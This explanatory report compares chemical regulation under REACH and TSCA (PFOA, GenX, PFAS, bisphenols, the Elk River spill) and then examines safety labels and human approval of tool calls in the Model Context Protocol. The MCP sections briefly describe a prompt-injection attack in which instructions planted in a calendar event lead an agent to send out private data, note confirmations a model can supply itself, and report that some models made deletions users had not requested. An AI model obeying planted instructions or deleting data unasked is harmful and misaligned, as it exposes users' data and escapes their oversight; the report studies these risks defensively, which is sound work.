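EPA never restricted PFOA under section 6. In 2006 it persuaded eight companies to cut their emissions and the PFOA content of their products by 95% by 2010, and to work toward eliminating both by 2015. The EU listed PFOA as a substance of very high concern in 2013 and adopted a REACH restriction in 2017, to apply from July 2020. By then the parties to the Stockholm Convention, a treaty on persistent pollutants, had agreed to eliminate PFOA, and the EU moved its restriction into the law that implements the treaty. It has since restricted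 related chemicals under the same law. Générations Futures' *PFAS : les PFCA à chaîne longue (C9 à C21) classés polluants* (2026) reports that a new EU regulation adds a group with longer carbon chains.

Americans' exposure to PFOA fell well before the European ban. According to the CDC, the average concentration in their blood dropped from about 5.2 nanograms per milliliter in 1999–2000 to about 1.4 in 2017–2018, a fall of 73%. They were evidently still taking in some PFOA after 1999, since the body gets rid of half of it in roughly three years and the concentration would otherwise have fallen by more than 98%. But most of the improvement came under a default-allow law, through a voluntary program backed by lawsuits and the threat of regulation.

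The best evidence of illness also came from a lawsuit. Residents near the Parkersburg plant sued DuPont in 2001, and the settlement paid for blood samples from about 69,000 people and a panel of three epidemiologists. Under the settlement, the standard of proof was whether a link between PFOA and each disease was more likely than not, and DuPont agreed not to dispute in general any link the panel found. In 2011 and 2012 the panel found probable links to six conditions, including kidney cancer, testicular cancer and thyroid disease. DuPont and its former subsidiary Chemours later paid $671 million to settle about 3,550 claims, roughly forty times the value of EPA's settlement.

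### GenX

DuPont replaced PFOA with GenX, a related chemical with a shorter carbon chain. Because GenX was new, EPA reviewed it before DuPont could sell it. EPA's scientists inferred from its similarity to PFOA that GenX would persist in the environment and might accumulate in people and poison them. In January 2009 EPA allowed production under a consent order, which required DuPont to do more tests and to capture or destroy 99% of the GenX that the process would otherwise release.

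The order applied to GenX made as a commercial product. Since about 1980, DuPont's plant near Fayetteville, North Carolina, had also been generating GenX as a byproduct of other processes and discharging it into the Cape Fear River. The rules on new chemicals exempted such byproducts. *Legacy and Emerging Perfluoroalkyl Substances Are Important Drinking Water Contaminants* (Sun, Arevalo and colleagues, 2016) reported an average of 631 nanograms per liter in water entering a treatment plant downstream, and found that treatment removed little of it. After a Wilmington newspaper reported these findings in June 2017, North Carolina's health department set a goal of 140 nanograms per liter, and Chemours, the plant's owner by then, agreed to stop the discharge.

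Kotlarz, McCord and colleagues (2020) tested the blood of 344 Wilmington residents and found no GenX. GenX leaves the body much faster than PFOA, and they took the samples months after the discharge had stopped, so its absence is weak evidence against earlier exposure. But they found other fluorinated compounds from the same plant in nearly everyone. Biomonitoring detects only what a laboratory knows to look for, and few laboratories had known about these compounds.

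DuPont began using GenX at Dordrecht, in the Netherlands, in 2012 and registered it under REACH. Dutch authorities later found it in the region's drinking water. They argued that GenX was a substance of very high concern because it persists, spreads easily in water and harmed laboratory animals. They drew on the registration data and on animal studies, including one that DuPont had run under EPA's order. ECHA listed GenX in 2019, which did not ban it, and the EU's General Court rejected Chemours' challenge to the listing in 2022.

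Regulators on both continents therefore had some data on GenX before most people had heard of it, but it still reached rivers on both. In North Carolina, the weakness was an exemption for byproducts, which better data on the commercial product would not have removed.

### Restricting the whole family

GenX is one of about 10,000 PFAS, and companies make and use more than 1,400 of them, according to the European Court of Auditors' *The EU approach to PFAS (“forever chemicals”)* (2026). Restricting one PFAS in the EU takes five years on average. If authorities could handle ten at a time, restricting 1,400 would take 700 years.

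The European Court of Auditors concluded that the "no data, no market" principle has remained largely theoretical for PFAS, because EU law has not produced enough information to judge the hazards of most of them. When the EU does restrict one, companies often switch to another PFAS that is already on the market. Enforcement is also uneven, and a third of the 27 member states ran no targeted checks for PFAS under chemicals law from 2020 to 2025.

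To get around the problem, five national authorities proposed restricting all PFAS in all uses, with exceptions. They announced their intention in July 2021 and filed the proposal in 2023, and two ECHA committees then examined it. The Committee for Risk Assessment judges hazards, emissions and risks, while the Committee for Socio-Economic Analysis considers costs, alternatives and how long industry needs to adapt, according to Linklaters' *EU universal PFAS restriction process enters its decisive phase*. The risk committee's final opinion, dated March 2, 2026, supported restricting PFAS as a group. The socio-economic committee adopted its final opinion on November 19, almost five and a half years after the process began, according to Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction*. It also backed EU-wide restrictions, and Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026) reports that the legislation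 is planned for early 2027.

The proposal's breadth had drawbacks. In June, ECHA (2026) listed eight sectors, including military uses, technical textiles and sealing materials, that the committees had not evaluated in detail themselves. The auditors add that nobody has started another PFAS restriction at EU level since the proposal, although some member states have adopted stricter rules.

All of this took so long partly because REACH reverses the burden of proof for registration but not for restriction. Authorities have to show that a chemical poses an unacceptable risk before the EU can restrict it. EPA has a similar burden under TSCA, although the EU authorities can base their case on the persistence of a whole family of chemicals without first proving how toxic each one is.

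In the United States, the dispute still concerns who makes PFAS and in what amounts. In December 2019, Congress told EPA to require a report from everyone who had manufactured a PFAS in any year since 2011 (EPA, 2026). EPA issued the rule in October 2023. Bergeson (2026), in *What Is Happening with EPA’s TSCA Section 8(a)(7) PFAS Reporting Rule?*, puts the expected cost to companies at nearly a billion dollars and notes that two administrations have postponed the reporting period several times. EPA attributed the first delay to its budget. Reporting is now due to start on January 31, 2027, or 60 days after a further rule takes effect, whichever is earlier, according to Faegre Drinker's *EPA Extends PFAS Reporting Start Date under TSCA Section 8(a)(7)* (2026).

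That further rule may also reduce what companies have to report. In November 2025 EPA proposed to exempt imported articles, impurities, byproducts and PFAS at concentrations of up to 0.1%. GenX entered the Cape Fear River as a byproduct, so the byproduct exemption could leave out a kind of release that has already contaminated a city's water. EPA says the extra time will help it write clear guidance "without unnecessary loopholes".

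### Bisphenol A and its substitutes

Manufacturers use bisphenol A (BPA) to make hard plastics and food can linings, and also used it to coat till receipt paper. It can mimic the hormone estrogen. Unlike PFOA, it leaves the body within about a day, so a urine test shows recent exposure and soon reflects a change in products.

In the CDC's surveys, the typical concentration of BPA in Americans' urine fell by about half, from roughly 2.6 micrograms per liter in 2003–2004 to about 1.2 ten years later. EPA had not restricted BPA under TSCA. Customers had begun asking for "BPA-free" products, and several states had banned BPA in baby bottles. The Food and Drug Administration ended its approval for that use in 2012 because manufacturers had already stopped it.

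Many manufacturers switched from BPA to bisphenol S (BPS) or bisphenol F (BPF), which have nearly the same structure. CDC scientists tested stored urine collected from American adults between 2000 and 2014 and found that BPA declined in the later years while BPS was detected more often. Lehmler, Liu and colleagues (2018) report in *Exposure to Bisphenol A, Bisphenol F, and Bisphenol S in U.S. Adults and Children* that 89% of people in the 2013–2014 national survey had detectable BPS and 67% had detectable BPF. Median concentrations in adults were about 0.37 micrograms per liter for BPS and 0.35 for BPF, compared with 1.24 for BPA.

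Gyllenhammar and colleagues (2017) found a similar pattern in the urine of first-time mothers in Uppsala, Sweden, with BPA falling and BPF rising from 2009 to 2014. Some of the BPF may have come from mustard, where it forms naturally, rather than from plastics. But no such natural source explains the rise of BPS in the American samples.

REACH probably contributed to the switch from BPA to BPS. The EU restricted BPA in receipt paper from January 2020. ECHA's risk committee had warned beforehand that BPS, the most likely replacement, might have similar effects, but paper makers switched to it anyway. ECHA listed BPS as a substance of very high concern only in 2023. The EU's 2024 ban on BPA in food packaging also covers other hazardous bisphenols, but it was adopted under food law, not REACH. Broader action under REACH has been slow. EEB's *Europe’s bold chemical safety drive is on ice* describes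 as effectively frozen nearly two thirds of the 22 files on the EU's 2022 list of planned restrictions, which includes bisphenols. The count comes from two groups that campaign for faster action.

Total exposure to the three bisphenols may still have fallen, because in the American survey the combined levels of BPS and BPF were smaller than the drop in BPA. Whether the risk fell depends on how potent the substitutes are, and toxicologists know much less about BPS and BPF than about BPA.

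Even for BPA, agencies disagree about how much exposure is safe. A joint European project found BPA in the urine of 92% of adults tested in 11 countries. In 2023 the European Food Safety Authority cut its tolerable daily intake by a factor of 20,000, which put most of these people over the limit. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment rejected the change and set a limit a thousand times higher than the new European one. Whether the urine samples indicate a widespread health risk or hardly any therefore depends on which limit is right.

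### The Elk River spill

On January 9, 2014, a corroded tank in Charleston, West Virginia, leaked about 10,000 gallons of coal-washing liquid into the Elk River, just upstream of the city's water intake. The main ingredient was 4-methylcyclohexanemethanol, or MCHM. Officials told some 300,000 people not to drink their tap water or use it for cooking or washing.

TSCA had grandfathered MCHM as an existing chemical. EPA had never required tests of it, and its safety data sheet listed "no data available" under many of the important headings. Its manufacturer, Eastman, had some unpublished animal studies, which it gave to officials after the spill.

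The CDC had to calculate a safe level within days, and it used a four-week study in which rats showed no ill effects at 100 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. It divided this dose by 10 because people may be more sensitive than rats, by 10 again because some people are more sensitive than others, and by 10 again because there were so few studies. The result was 0.1 milligrams per kilogram a day. A child who weighs 10 kilograms and drinks a liter of water a day would reach that dose if the water contained 1 milligram per liter, or one part per million, which became the official limit.

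Officials began lifting the ban on January 13. Two days later the CDC advised pregnant women to keep drinking bottled water until MCHM was undetectable, because it had so little data. On January 21 Freedom Industries, which owned the tank, disclosed that a second chemical had leaked. In April an independent panel recommended a limit of 0.12 parts per million, about an eighth of the CDC's. The panel relied on the same rat study but assumed that the most exposed person was a bottle-fed infant, and it accounted for vapor and skin contact.

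State and federal health officials counted 369 emergency-room visits for symptoms linked to the water, mostly nausea, rashes and vomiting, and 13 of these patients stayed in the hospital. Nobody could establish how many of these cases MCHM had caused. Later animal tests by the US National Toxicology Program broadly supported the CDC's limit. The missing data may therefore have caused less harm through poisoning than through days of contradictory advice, lost business and distrust of the water.

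REACH would have helped with some of this. A company that makes or imports at least 10 tonnes of a chemical a year has to file a four-week toxicity study, which Eastman already had, and a screening test for effects on reproduction and development. Officials could have looked up the four-week study in a public database, and the screening test bears directly on the advice to pregnant women. An existing chemical made or imported in smaller amounts might have had no toxicity data in Europe either.

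A dossier would not have repaired the tank. West Virginia had no program for inspecting such tanks and passed a law to create one within months. The missing data made the emergency worse but did not cause it. Similarly, the company could learn from a label on `clean_up_records` whether its 412 rows can be restored, but the label would not restore them.

### What the benefit estimates measure

The largest claimed benefits of REACH are forecasts. In its 2003 impact assessment, the Commission suggested that the law might bring health benefits of €50 billion over 30 years. It assumed that chemicals cause 1% of all disease in the EU and that REACH would prevent a tenth of that, or about 4,500 deaths a year. If each death avoided is worth €1 million, and the benefits begin after ten years and run for twenty, discounting at 3% a year gives €50 billion. The Commission called the figure illustrative.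 Halving the assumed share of disease that REACH prevents would halve the benefit, and that share was not based on measurement.

ECHA's estimates for individual restrictions have a firmer basis. In a 2021 report on the restrictions proposed from 2016 to 2020, the agency put the health benefits at about €2.1 billion a year and the costs at about €0.5 billion. For each chemical, analysts estimate how many people are exposed to it and how many cases of a disease a restriction would prevent. They multiply the number of cases by a value per case, based on medical costs, lost work and what people say they would pay to avoid the illness.

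These too are predictions made before the restrictions took effect, and they cover only restrictions that authorities thought worth proposing. ECHA also leaves some benefits out of the total. For persistent chemicals such as PFOA, where nobody can count future cases, its committees compare the cost of a restriction with the kilograms of emissions it prevents. By contrast, after the asbestos ruling, EPA could hardly have defended a ban under the original TSCA without quantifying the harm.

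A European Commission study of January 2026 estimated what PFAS pollution costs society under four scenarios. According to the Food Packaging Forum's *Environmental remediation of PFAS could cost €1.5 trillion says European Commission report*, cleaning up the environment could cost €1.5 trillion, while a complete ban by 2040 could save €110 billion. These figures suggest that keeping persistent chemicals out of the environment is far cheaper than removing them later. However, the savings are an estimate for a future ban, not a measure of what REACH has achieved so far.

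### Why comparing the EU with the US does not settle it

Comparing disease rates or blood tests in the EU and the US since 2007 would not isolate the effect of the default, because actions taken in one place can also change exposure in the other. The eight companies that gave up PFOA in EPA's program included European and Japanese firms that sold worldwide, so Europeans' exposure probably fell partly because of an American agreement. Likewise, a manufacturer that changes a product for the EU may sell the new version everywhere.

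Other laws and pressures also had effects during the same period. Food law removed BPA from European baby bottles, a treaty led to the final EU ban on PFOA, and DuPont had to pay far more because of lawsuits than because of EPA action. American companies face a greater threat of such suits than European companies do, which may partly make up for the weaker American duty to test.

The last REACH registration deadline for existing chemicals was in 2018, and many cancers take decades to appear. Even a very successful REACH would have had little effect on cancer statistics by 2026, so the absence of a visible improvement is weak evidence against it.

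A better test would compare similar chemicals within the EU, some just above a tonnage threshold and some just below, and track their levels in people's urine or blood. It would still be difficult, because companies choose their volumes and laboratories measure only a small number of chemicals.

The cases do support some narrower conclusions. People's exposure to a chemical falls when companies remove it from products, whether they do so because of a regulator, a treaty or their customers, and the fall can begin well before any ban. How much health improves depends on the replacement, so rules that cover groups of closely related chemicals should protect people better than rules that cover one chemical at a time. Public data are useful even without a restriction, as the Elk River spill showed. But requiring data does not seem to reduce exposure by itself, because authorities still have to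 make the case for removing a chemical.

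## Unlabeled tools and false labels in the Model Context Protocol

Agent tools come with much less documentation than chemicals registered under REACH. MCP's closest equivalent to a safety dossier is an optional label with a few yes-or-no fields.

### Four hints and their defaults

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has had four fields for describing a tool's risk since March 2025. The fields are called hints in the schema, which defines the format of MCP messages, and each has a default value that applies if the programmer leaves it out.

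| Field | Meaning if true | Default | How a host should read the unlabeled `clean_up_records` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | false | It may change data |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive changes (if false, it only adds things) | true | It may destroy data |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same inputs has no further effect | false | Repeating a call may do more damage |
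| `openWorldHint` | The tool may interact with outside entities, as a web search does | true | It may reach outside systems |

The defaults for an unlabeled tool are worst-case values. For `clean_up_records`, the default that the tool changes data is correct. The default that repeating a call has further effects is probably wrong, since a second run with the same cutoff date would find nothing left to clean up. The default that the tool interacts with outside systems is also wrong if the code touches only the company's own database. The company most needs to know whether the tool destroys data, and the default that it does is only a cautious guess.

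Even a correct label would not show whether the 412 rows still exist. Setting `destructiveHint` to false means the tool only adds things, but archiving also removes rows from the original table. A careful programmer would therefore set the field to true whether the tool archives rows or erases them. Trofimov and Novikov (2026) point out in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* that none of the four hints covers how to undo a change or how to find out whether an interrupted call took effect. A programmer can explain these things in the tool's description, but a host would then have to interpret each description separately.

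Because unlabeled tools are treated as the worst case by default, a programmer can improve a tool's treatment only by making a favorable claim, such as that it is read-only or only adds data. Labeling a tool destructive has the same effect as leaving it unlabeled. In March 2026, the Model Context Protocol's maintainers therefore advised programmers to mark read-only tools as read-only, additive tools as non-destructive and self-contained tools as closed, but a dishonest programmer would want to make the same claims.

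### What an untrusted label is worth

MCP's designers debated this problem when they reviewed the original proposal. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, wrote that the information would be very useful if a host could trust it, but wondered what a host could do with a flag it could not trust. Basil Hosmer argued that hosts should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the title, which is only a display name.

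They settled on a compromise. Model Context Protocol explains that all the fields are hints, which hosts must treat as untrusted by default, though a host may rely on them more the better it knows the server. The security officer might rely on a label if her own colleagues wrote the server, but not on the same label from a stranger. In practice, she has to find out who wrote the tool before she can use its label to judge what the tool does.

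For permission decisions, Hosmer's position follows from the defaults, which assume the worst about a tool. An unfavorable label adds nothing to that assumption, and a favorable label from an untrusted server is unsafe to act on. His view is close to the schema's rule that hosts should never base decisions about using a tool on annotations from untrusted servers.

The compromise makes more sense for other uses. A wrong display name does little harm, and a company's policy software can combine a label with other evidence about the server. A warning that a tool deletes files also helps if the host does not apply the worst-case defaults, and hosts vary in how strictly they apply them. But a server can delete files through a tool labeled read-only, so the maintainers recommend enforcing limits with network controls or a sandbox, an environment that restricts what code can reach.

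The current version of the protocol, released on July 28, 2026, did not change these rules. Its tools page still makes annotations optional and untrusted by default, and its schema keeps the same four hints and defaults. The release announcement lists changes to connections, caching and authorization, but none to annotations (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

One of the changes may also help by letting a server pause a call and ask the user for confirmation without holding a connection open. Supabase, a database company, welcomed this as a way to check with the user before a query deletes data. But it protects users only if the server's programmer chooses to add such a check.

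Six proposals would expand the labels, according to Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated April 20, 2026. The four on the initial agenda of the charter's group were still drafts. The group can recommend changes but cannot adopt them. It is considering, among other things, labels that can change from one call to the next. These would suit a tool that runs any database command it receives, because it may read data in one call and delete it in the next. A fixed label for such a tool has to describe the worst possible call, or it will be false for some calls.

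Some dangers come from combining tools, so a label on one tool cannot describe them. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, reads content from untrusted sources and can send information out. An attacker can plant instructions in a calendar event, for example, and the agent may follow them and send the attacker private data. Researchers have demonstrated such an attack using a calendar server and a tool that runs code. Some of the proposed labels would help a host detect when a session has all three capabilities.

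### How many tools carry a label

To find out how programmers use the existing fields, Trofimov and Novikov took a snapshot of the official MCP registry on July 27, 2026. It contained 18,688 servers, of which 9,234 had an address they could contact over the internet. They requested a list of tools from each of these without running any. Of the servers contacted, 4,838 returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291 tools.

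Although 74.0% of the tools had at least one of the four label fields, most of those tools came from a single publisher. That publisher, pipeworx-io, supplied 45.0% of all the tools and filled in all four fields on every one.

| Share of tools with | All tools | Without the largest publisher |
|---|---|---|
| At least one field | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| All four fields | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| No label | 26.0% | 47.2% |
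| A `destructiveHint` that applies | 12.9% | 11.7% |
| A declaration that the tool is destructive | 3.1% | 3.2% |

The right-hand column is the better guide to how programmers behave, because one publisher's template may reflect a single decision repeated thousands of times. The published figures imply that about four in five of that publisher's tools have the same values: read-only, non-destructive, safe to repeat and open to outside systems. These values may all be correct, but they are weak evidence that anyone considered each tool separately.

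The 12.9% in the table leaves out tools labeled read-only, because the schema makes `destructiveHint` meaningless for them. About two-thirds of all tools have a `destructiveHint`, but most of these are also labeled read-only. A host can still use a read-only label, because if it is true, the tool destroys nothing. Counting these labels too, at least 66% of all tools have a label that bears on whether they can destroy something, or at least 38% excluding the largest publisher's tools.

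Where the destructiveness field applies, about three-quarters of the labels mark the tool as non-destructive. This could be because programmers gain nothing by declaring a tool destructive, but tools that only add data may also be more common than destructive ones.

The census covers only servers that the researchers could reach. More than 4,000 others failed to connect, and another 9,454 had no remote address, so the researchers would have had to install and run them. Labels on those servers may be better or worse. The researchers recorded what programmers had declared without checking whether it was true.

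### Descriptions that do not match the code

The closest evidence on false labels comes from a study of tool descriptions, which a model reads when it chooses a tool. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared tools' descriptions with their code on 2,214 Python servers in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*. They sorted the mismatches into seven types, illustrated here with their example of a file-search tool.

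| Type | Description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Overclaimed function | Searches local and cloud files | Searches only local files |
| Undeclared function | Searches local files | Also searches cloud storage |
| Misclaimed function | Searches local files | Deletes a local file |
| Ambiguous function | "Process local files" | Searches local files |
| Hidden use of resources | Searches local files | First builds an index of the whole disk |
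| Hidden change | Searches local files | Also opens the folder's permissions to everyone |
| Hidden data leak | Searches local files | Also uploads the search terms to a remote server |

By this scheme, "Cleans up old records in a table" is probably ambiguous, because it fits both archiving and deletion.

The researchers' checking program collects a tool's code, including the functions it calls, and has a language model compare it with the tool's description twice. The first prompt asks whether the two are consistent, and the second asks whether they are inconsistent. If the answers conflict, a third prompt decides. In a manually checked sample, the first prompt alone missed more than half of the mismatches. The second caught them all, but about a fifth of the mismatches it reported were not real.

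The program extracted 19,200 tools and found 1,907 of them (9.93%) inconsistent. The 19,200 tools include 2,170 with no description. Among the 17,030 tools that had one, 11.2% were inconsistent.

To measure the program's accuracy, the researchers examined 200 tools it had flagged and 200 it had cleared. Eight of the flagged tools were consistent, and five of the cleared tools were inconsistent. The program had therefore flagged 96% of the first group correctly, and it detected 97.5% of the mismatches in this sample.

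The program probably caught a smaller share of the mismatches in the full collection, where cleared tools outnumber flagged ones by about eight to one. If 5 in every 200 cleared tools were inconsistent there too, the program would have missed about 380 mismatches and caught about 83% of the total. About 13% of the tools with descriptions would then be inconsistent. These estimates are rough because they depend on only five missed cases.

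Many mismatches between a tool's description and its code can arise without bad intent. Shi and colleagues give the example of a tool described as a weather lookup. Its code also stores the city in a local history, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service, perhaps to improve later recommendations. A programmer thinking only of the forecast might falsely label this tool read-only, even though it changes stored data.

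Other mismatches matter more. One trading tool was described as requiring the user to approve each order, but its code submitted orders directly. Another tool, described as converting PDF files locally, uploaded them to an outside service.

The 9.93% counts every kind of mismatch between description and behavior, not just tools that secretly do something dangerous. The most common mismatch, at 35% of cases, was an overclaimed function. This often means only that the tool does less than its description promises, although the missing approval step in the trading tool also counts as overclaiming. Hidden side effects were the main problem in about a quarter of the cases, or just under 3% of the tools with descriptions. The researchers did not measure the share of false annotations, which could be lower or higher. A programmer might take more care over a yes-or-no field than over a sentence, or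 might copy the field from a template without thinking.

About 8% of the servers accounted for 60% of the mismatches, so a reviewer who finds several false descriptions on one server has good reason to check its other tools.

### How many tools act

How much a wrong or missing label matters depends on what tools can do. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined 177,436 public MCP tools published between November 2024 and February 2026. A language model sorted them by whether they read data, reason about it or act, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Human reviewers agreed with the model's choice 81% of the time.

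Tools that act make up only 36% of published tools but about 65% of downloads, up from 27% of downloads at the start of the period. Much of the growth came from tools that let an agent control a browser or a whole computer. The download figures are rough because they cover only a fifth of the servers, record installations instead of actual calls, and count every tool on a server each time someone installs that server.

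If unlabeled tools resemble the rest, MCP's worst-case assumption is wrong about most published tools, because most do not change anything. It is wrong less often about the tools people install. Even tools that act are not necessarily destructive, since acting includes sending an email or adding a row.

### Which of these problems a default can cure

A default works best when a tool has no label. If the host blocks `clean_up_records` until it has one, the missing label can no longer lead to lost rows, and the programmer has a reason to add it. This works only if the host acts on the default, and it also blocks harmless tools whose programmers never label them.

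An uninformative label is harder to deal with because the field is filled in, so it passes a simple check for a label. The host's maker can fix part of this by treating a field that does not apply as empty. But some accurate labels are also uninformative. A tool that controls a browser can read a news page or empty a bank account, so its accurate label has the same four values as no label. Stein found that such general-purpose tools made up about half of downloads by early 2026. To judge them, a host needs information about the particular call or more detailed labels than MCP now has.

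No default can correct a false label, because a default applies only when evidence is missing, and a false label looks like evidence. A stricter default can even lead to more false labels. Suppose that 36 of every 100 tools act, as in Stein's sample, and that programmers correctly label the other 64 as read-only. If programmers also give read-only labels to one in ten of the tools that act, about 5% of all read-only labels are false (3.6 of 67.6). If hosts then begin to block unlabeled tools, and programmers respond by giving read-only labels to half of the tools that act, the false share rises to 22% (18 of 82).

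The figures of one in ten and one half are invented, and most programmers may well answer honestly. The example still shows why a rule that requires labels also needs a standard of proof for them. Without one, the rule has the same weakness as ECHA's completeness check, which ignores the quality of the data. To catch a false label on `clean_up_records`, someone other than the programmer has to read the code, or run the tool on a copy of the database and count the rows.

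## When applications ask a person before a tool runs

If nobody has checked the code behind `clean_up_records`, the last chance to prevent a mistaken deletion is for a person to see the call before it runs. The host can ask that person before forwarding the call, or the server can send a question for the host to relay, though some hosts don't relay such questions.

Whether a person is asked before a tool runs therefore depends on how two separately written programs work together. Yao and colleagues studied both kinds of program in November 2026 by reading their source code.

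### What servers do

Yao and colleagues started from the 29,242 GitHub repositories in the official MCP registry. Of these, 17,554 were public, active, original projects in Python, TypeScript or JavaScript. They sampled the 200 most popular and 800 others at random. A rule-based program found 16,711 tools in this sample and flagged 1,995 as possibly destructive, for example because a tool's name contained "delete" or "send".

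The researchers sampled 366 of the flagged tools and had two language models from different companies classify each one from its code. A tool counted as destructive if some call to it could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. The two models' classifications matched for 89% of the tools, and a third model settled the rest. In total, 269 tools were classified as destructive.

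Two people then labeled 60 of the tools without seeing the models' labels. Their labels matched the models' labels for the kind of confirmation in 58 cases, and for destructiveness in 51 of the 56 cases they were sure of. In all five mismatches on destructiveness, the models labeled as destructive an action that the people considered reversible or harmless, so the study probably counts somewhat too many tools as destructive.

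The flagging program also missed 83% of the destructive tools in 40 repositories that the researchers examined in full. The estimates below include a correction for these misses.

| What the server does before a destructive action | Estimated share of destructive tools |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% |
| Labels the tool destructive, but never asks | 20% |
| Requires a confirmation that the model can supply itself | 8.9% |
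| Asks the user, but goes ahead if the host cannot relay the question | 0.2% |
| Refuses unless a person has answered | 0.5% |

An estimated 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation on the server side (the first two rows combined, with a 95% confidence interval of 82% to 95%). The split between those two rows is much less certain. A tool in the third row might refuse to run unless the call includes `confirm=true`, which the model can add.

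Most servers that ask the user don't require an answer. In the whole sample, 168 tools ask by default before a destructive action. If the host cannot relay the question, 30 of them run anyway, 100 accept a confirmation from the model instead, and 38 refuse.

### What hosts do

Yao and colleagues also examined 41 popular open-source hosts. Of these, 25 were applications, such as coding assistants and chat programs, and 16 were software development kits (SDKs), which programmers use to build their own agents. An AI coding agent traced what each host does with an ordinary tool call in a fresh installation. A second agent from another company independently traced 20 of the hosts and reached the same result for each.

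Thirty-two of the 41 hosts had no approval step by default, including 16 of the 25 applications and all 16 SDKs. Seven applications, including the code editor VS Code, prompted the user before ordinary calls. OpenAI's Codex CLI used the tool's labels to determine whether to prompt, and Qwen Code used a language model. In the other 39 hosts, labeling a tool destructive did not affect whether the host prompted the user.

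*An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) found much the same in a larger and less selective collection. Of 1,723 applications on GitHub, 37.2% had a step that holds a tool call until the user approves it. More than 90% kept some log of what happened, which helps only after any damage has been done.

Programmers who write tool servers or SDKs often expect someone else to ask a person for approval. Yao and colleagues quote the developer of a server for the mapping program QGIS, who turned off its confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". SDK makers leave approval to whoever builds an application with the SDK. Twelve of the 16 SDKs offer an approval option or a place to add one, but none turns it on by default.

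Either choice would be harmless if the other side asked. But one server in the registry has a tool that deletes a whole database. The tool asks the user first, but if the host cannot relay the question, it deletes the database anyway. The chat application LibreChat and the coding assistant Cline neither relay such questions nor prompt by default, so a user of either could lose the database without being asked.

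### What happens when they meet

Yao and colleagues paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each host, weighting the tools to represent the registry. In 60.7% of the pairs with the 25 applications, the tool would run without enforced approval. Including the SDKs raises the share to 74.9%. In live tests, when nothing stopped them, some models also made deletions that the user had not requested.

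The application's default determines most of the result. Servers put a question to the user in only about 3% of server-application pairs, so the 60.7% is close to the share of applications with no approval step (64%).

This makes the figure sensitive to the choice of applications. When the researchers added seven closed-source products, including Claude Code and Cursor, the unapproved share fell to 47.5%. The share would be almost exactly that if none of the seven ever ran destructive tools without approval, although the researchers had to rely on documentation for these products. Neither percentage measures how often real users are not asked, because each application counts equally, however many people use it, and users can change the defaults.

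The researchers then calculated what different rules would do. The table gives their results for the 25 open-source applications.

| Rule | Destructive: runs unapproved | Destructive: server refuses | Flagged but harmless: user gets a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current defaults | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host relays servers' questions | 56.7% | 0% | 35.2% |
| Every host prompts unless a label says the tool is read-only or non-destructive | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
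| Every destructive tool refuses unless a person has answered the server | 0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Relaying servers' questions to users would achieve little, because so few servers ask any. If servers refused whenever they couldn't ask, most destructive tools would stop working in most applications. Some servers would refuse even after the user had approved the host's own prompt, because they can't detect that approval. Yao and colleagues suggest that MCP should let a host declare that it obtains human approval, so that servers need to refuse only when nobody has asked the user.

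If applications asked a person before running any tool without a safe label, they would follow MCP's written default, and `clean_up_records` would trigger a prompt in every application. Nearly all the remaining 5.4% are destructive tools labeled as safe. Including the tools that the flagging program missed raises this share to at least 10.6% across all 41 hosts.

The fall from 60.7% to 5.4% cannot be compared directly with the rise from 32.5% to 82.6%, because the percentages are of different groups of tools. The first pair covers only destructive tools, while the second covers tools that the program flagged as destructive but that turned out not to be, which leaves out most ordinary harmless tools.

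Suppose an agent makes 100 calls to flagged tools in an average application, and only five go to destructive tools. Under current defaults, about three of those five run unapproved, and the user answers about 31 prompts for the 95 harmless calls. Under the stricter rule, almost none of the five run unapproved, but the user answers about 78 prompts for harmless calls. She therefore sees about three more destructive calls but answers almost 50 more prompts. The figure of five is invented, and the example also assumes that people use all tools and applications equally. But if destructive calls are rare, most of the extra prompts will be false alarms, and the stricter rule protects the user only if she still reads the prompts for destructive calls.

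### How often people approve

Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, according to the company's post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

Most commands are harmless, so even a careful user would approve most of them, and a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To find out whether users notice a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

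The testers had none of their own files at risk in the test environment, so real users may do better than 13.6%. Anthropic was also arguing for an automatic alternative to prompts. The decline during sessions is harder to dismiss because the stakes stayed the same throughout, though the testers who answered the most prompts may also have clicked fastest.

Developers reported similar habits in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 users of coding agents. In the survey, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Respondents most often did this for access to the internet, outside services or connected tools.

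Knowing about security or privacy problems with agents did not seem to make developers more careful. In the same survey, 70% of developers who knew of such a problem often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after adjusting for how much they used agents. The survey relied on volunteers' accounts of their own behavior, so it is better evidence that the habit is common than of its exact frequency.

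People without a software background did much better in a different kind of test. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), participants supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions on a travel day. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action refused about 60% of these.

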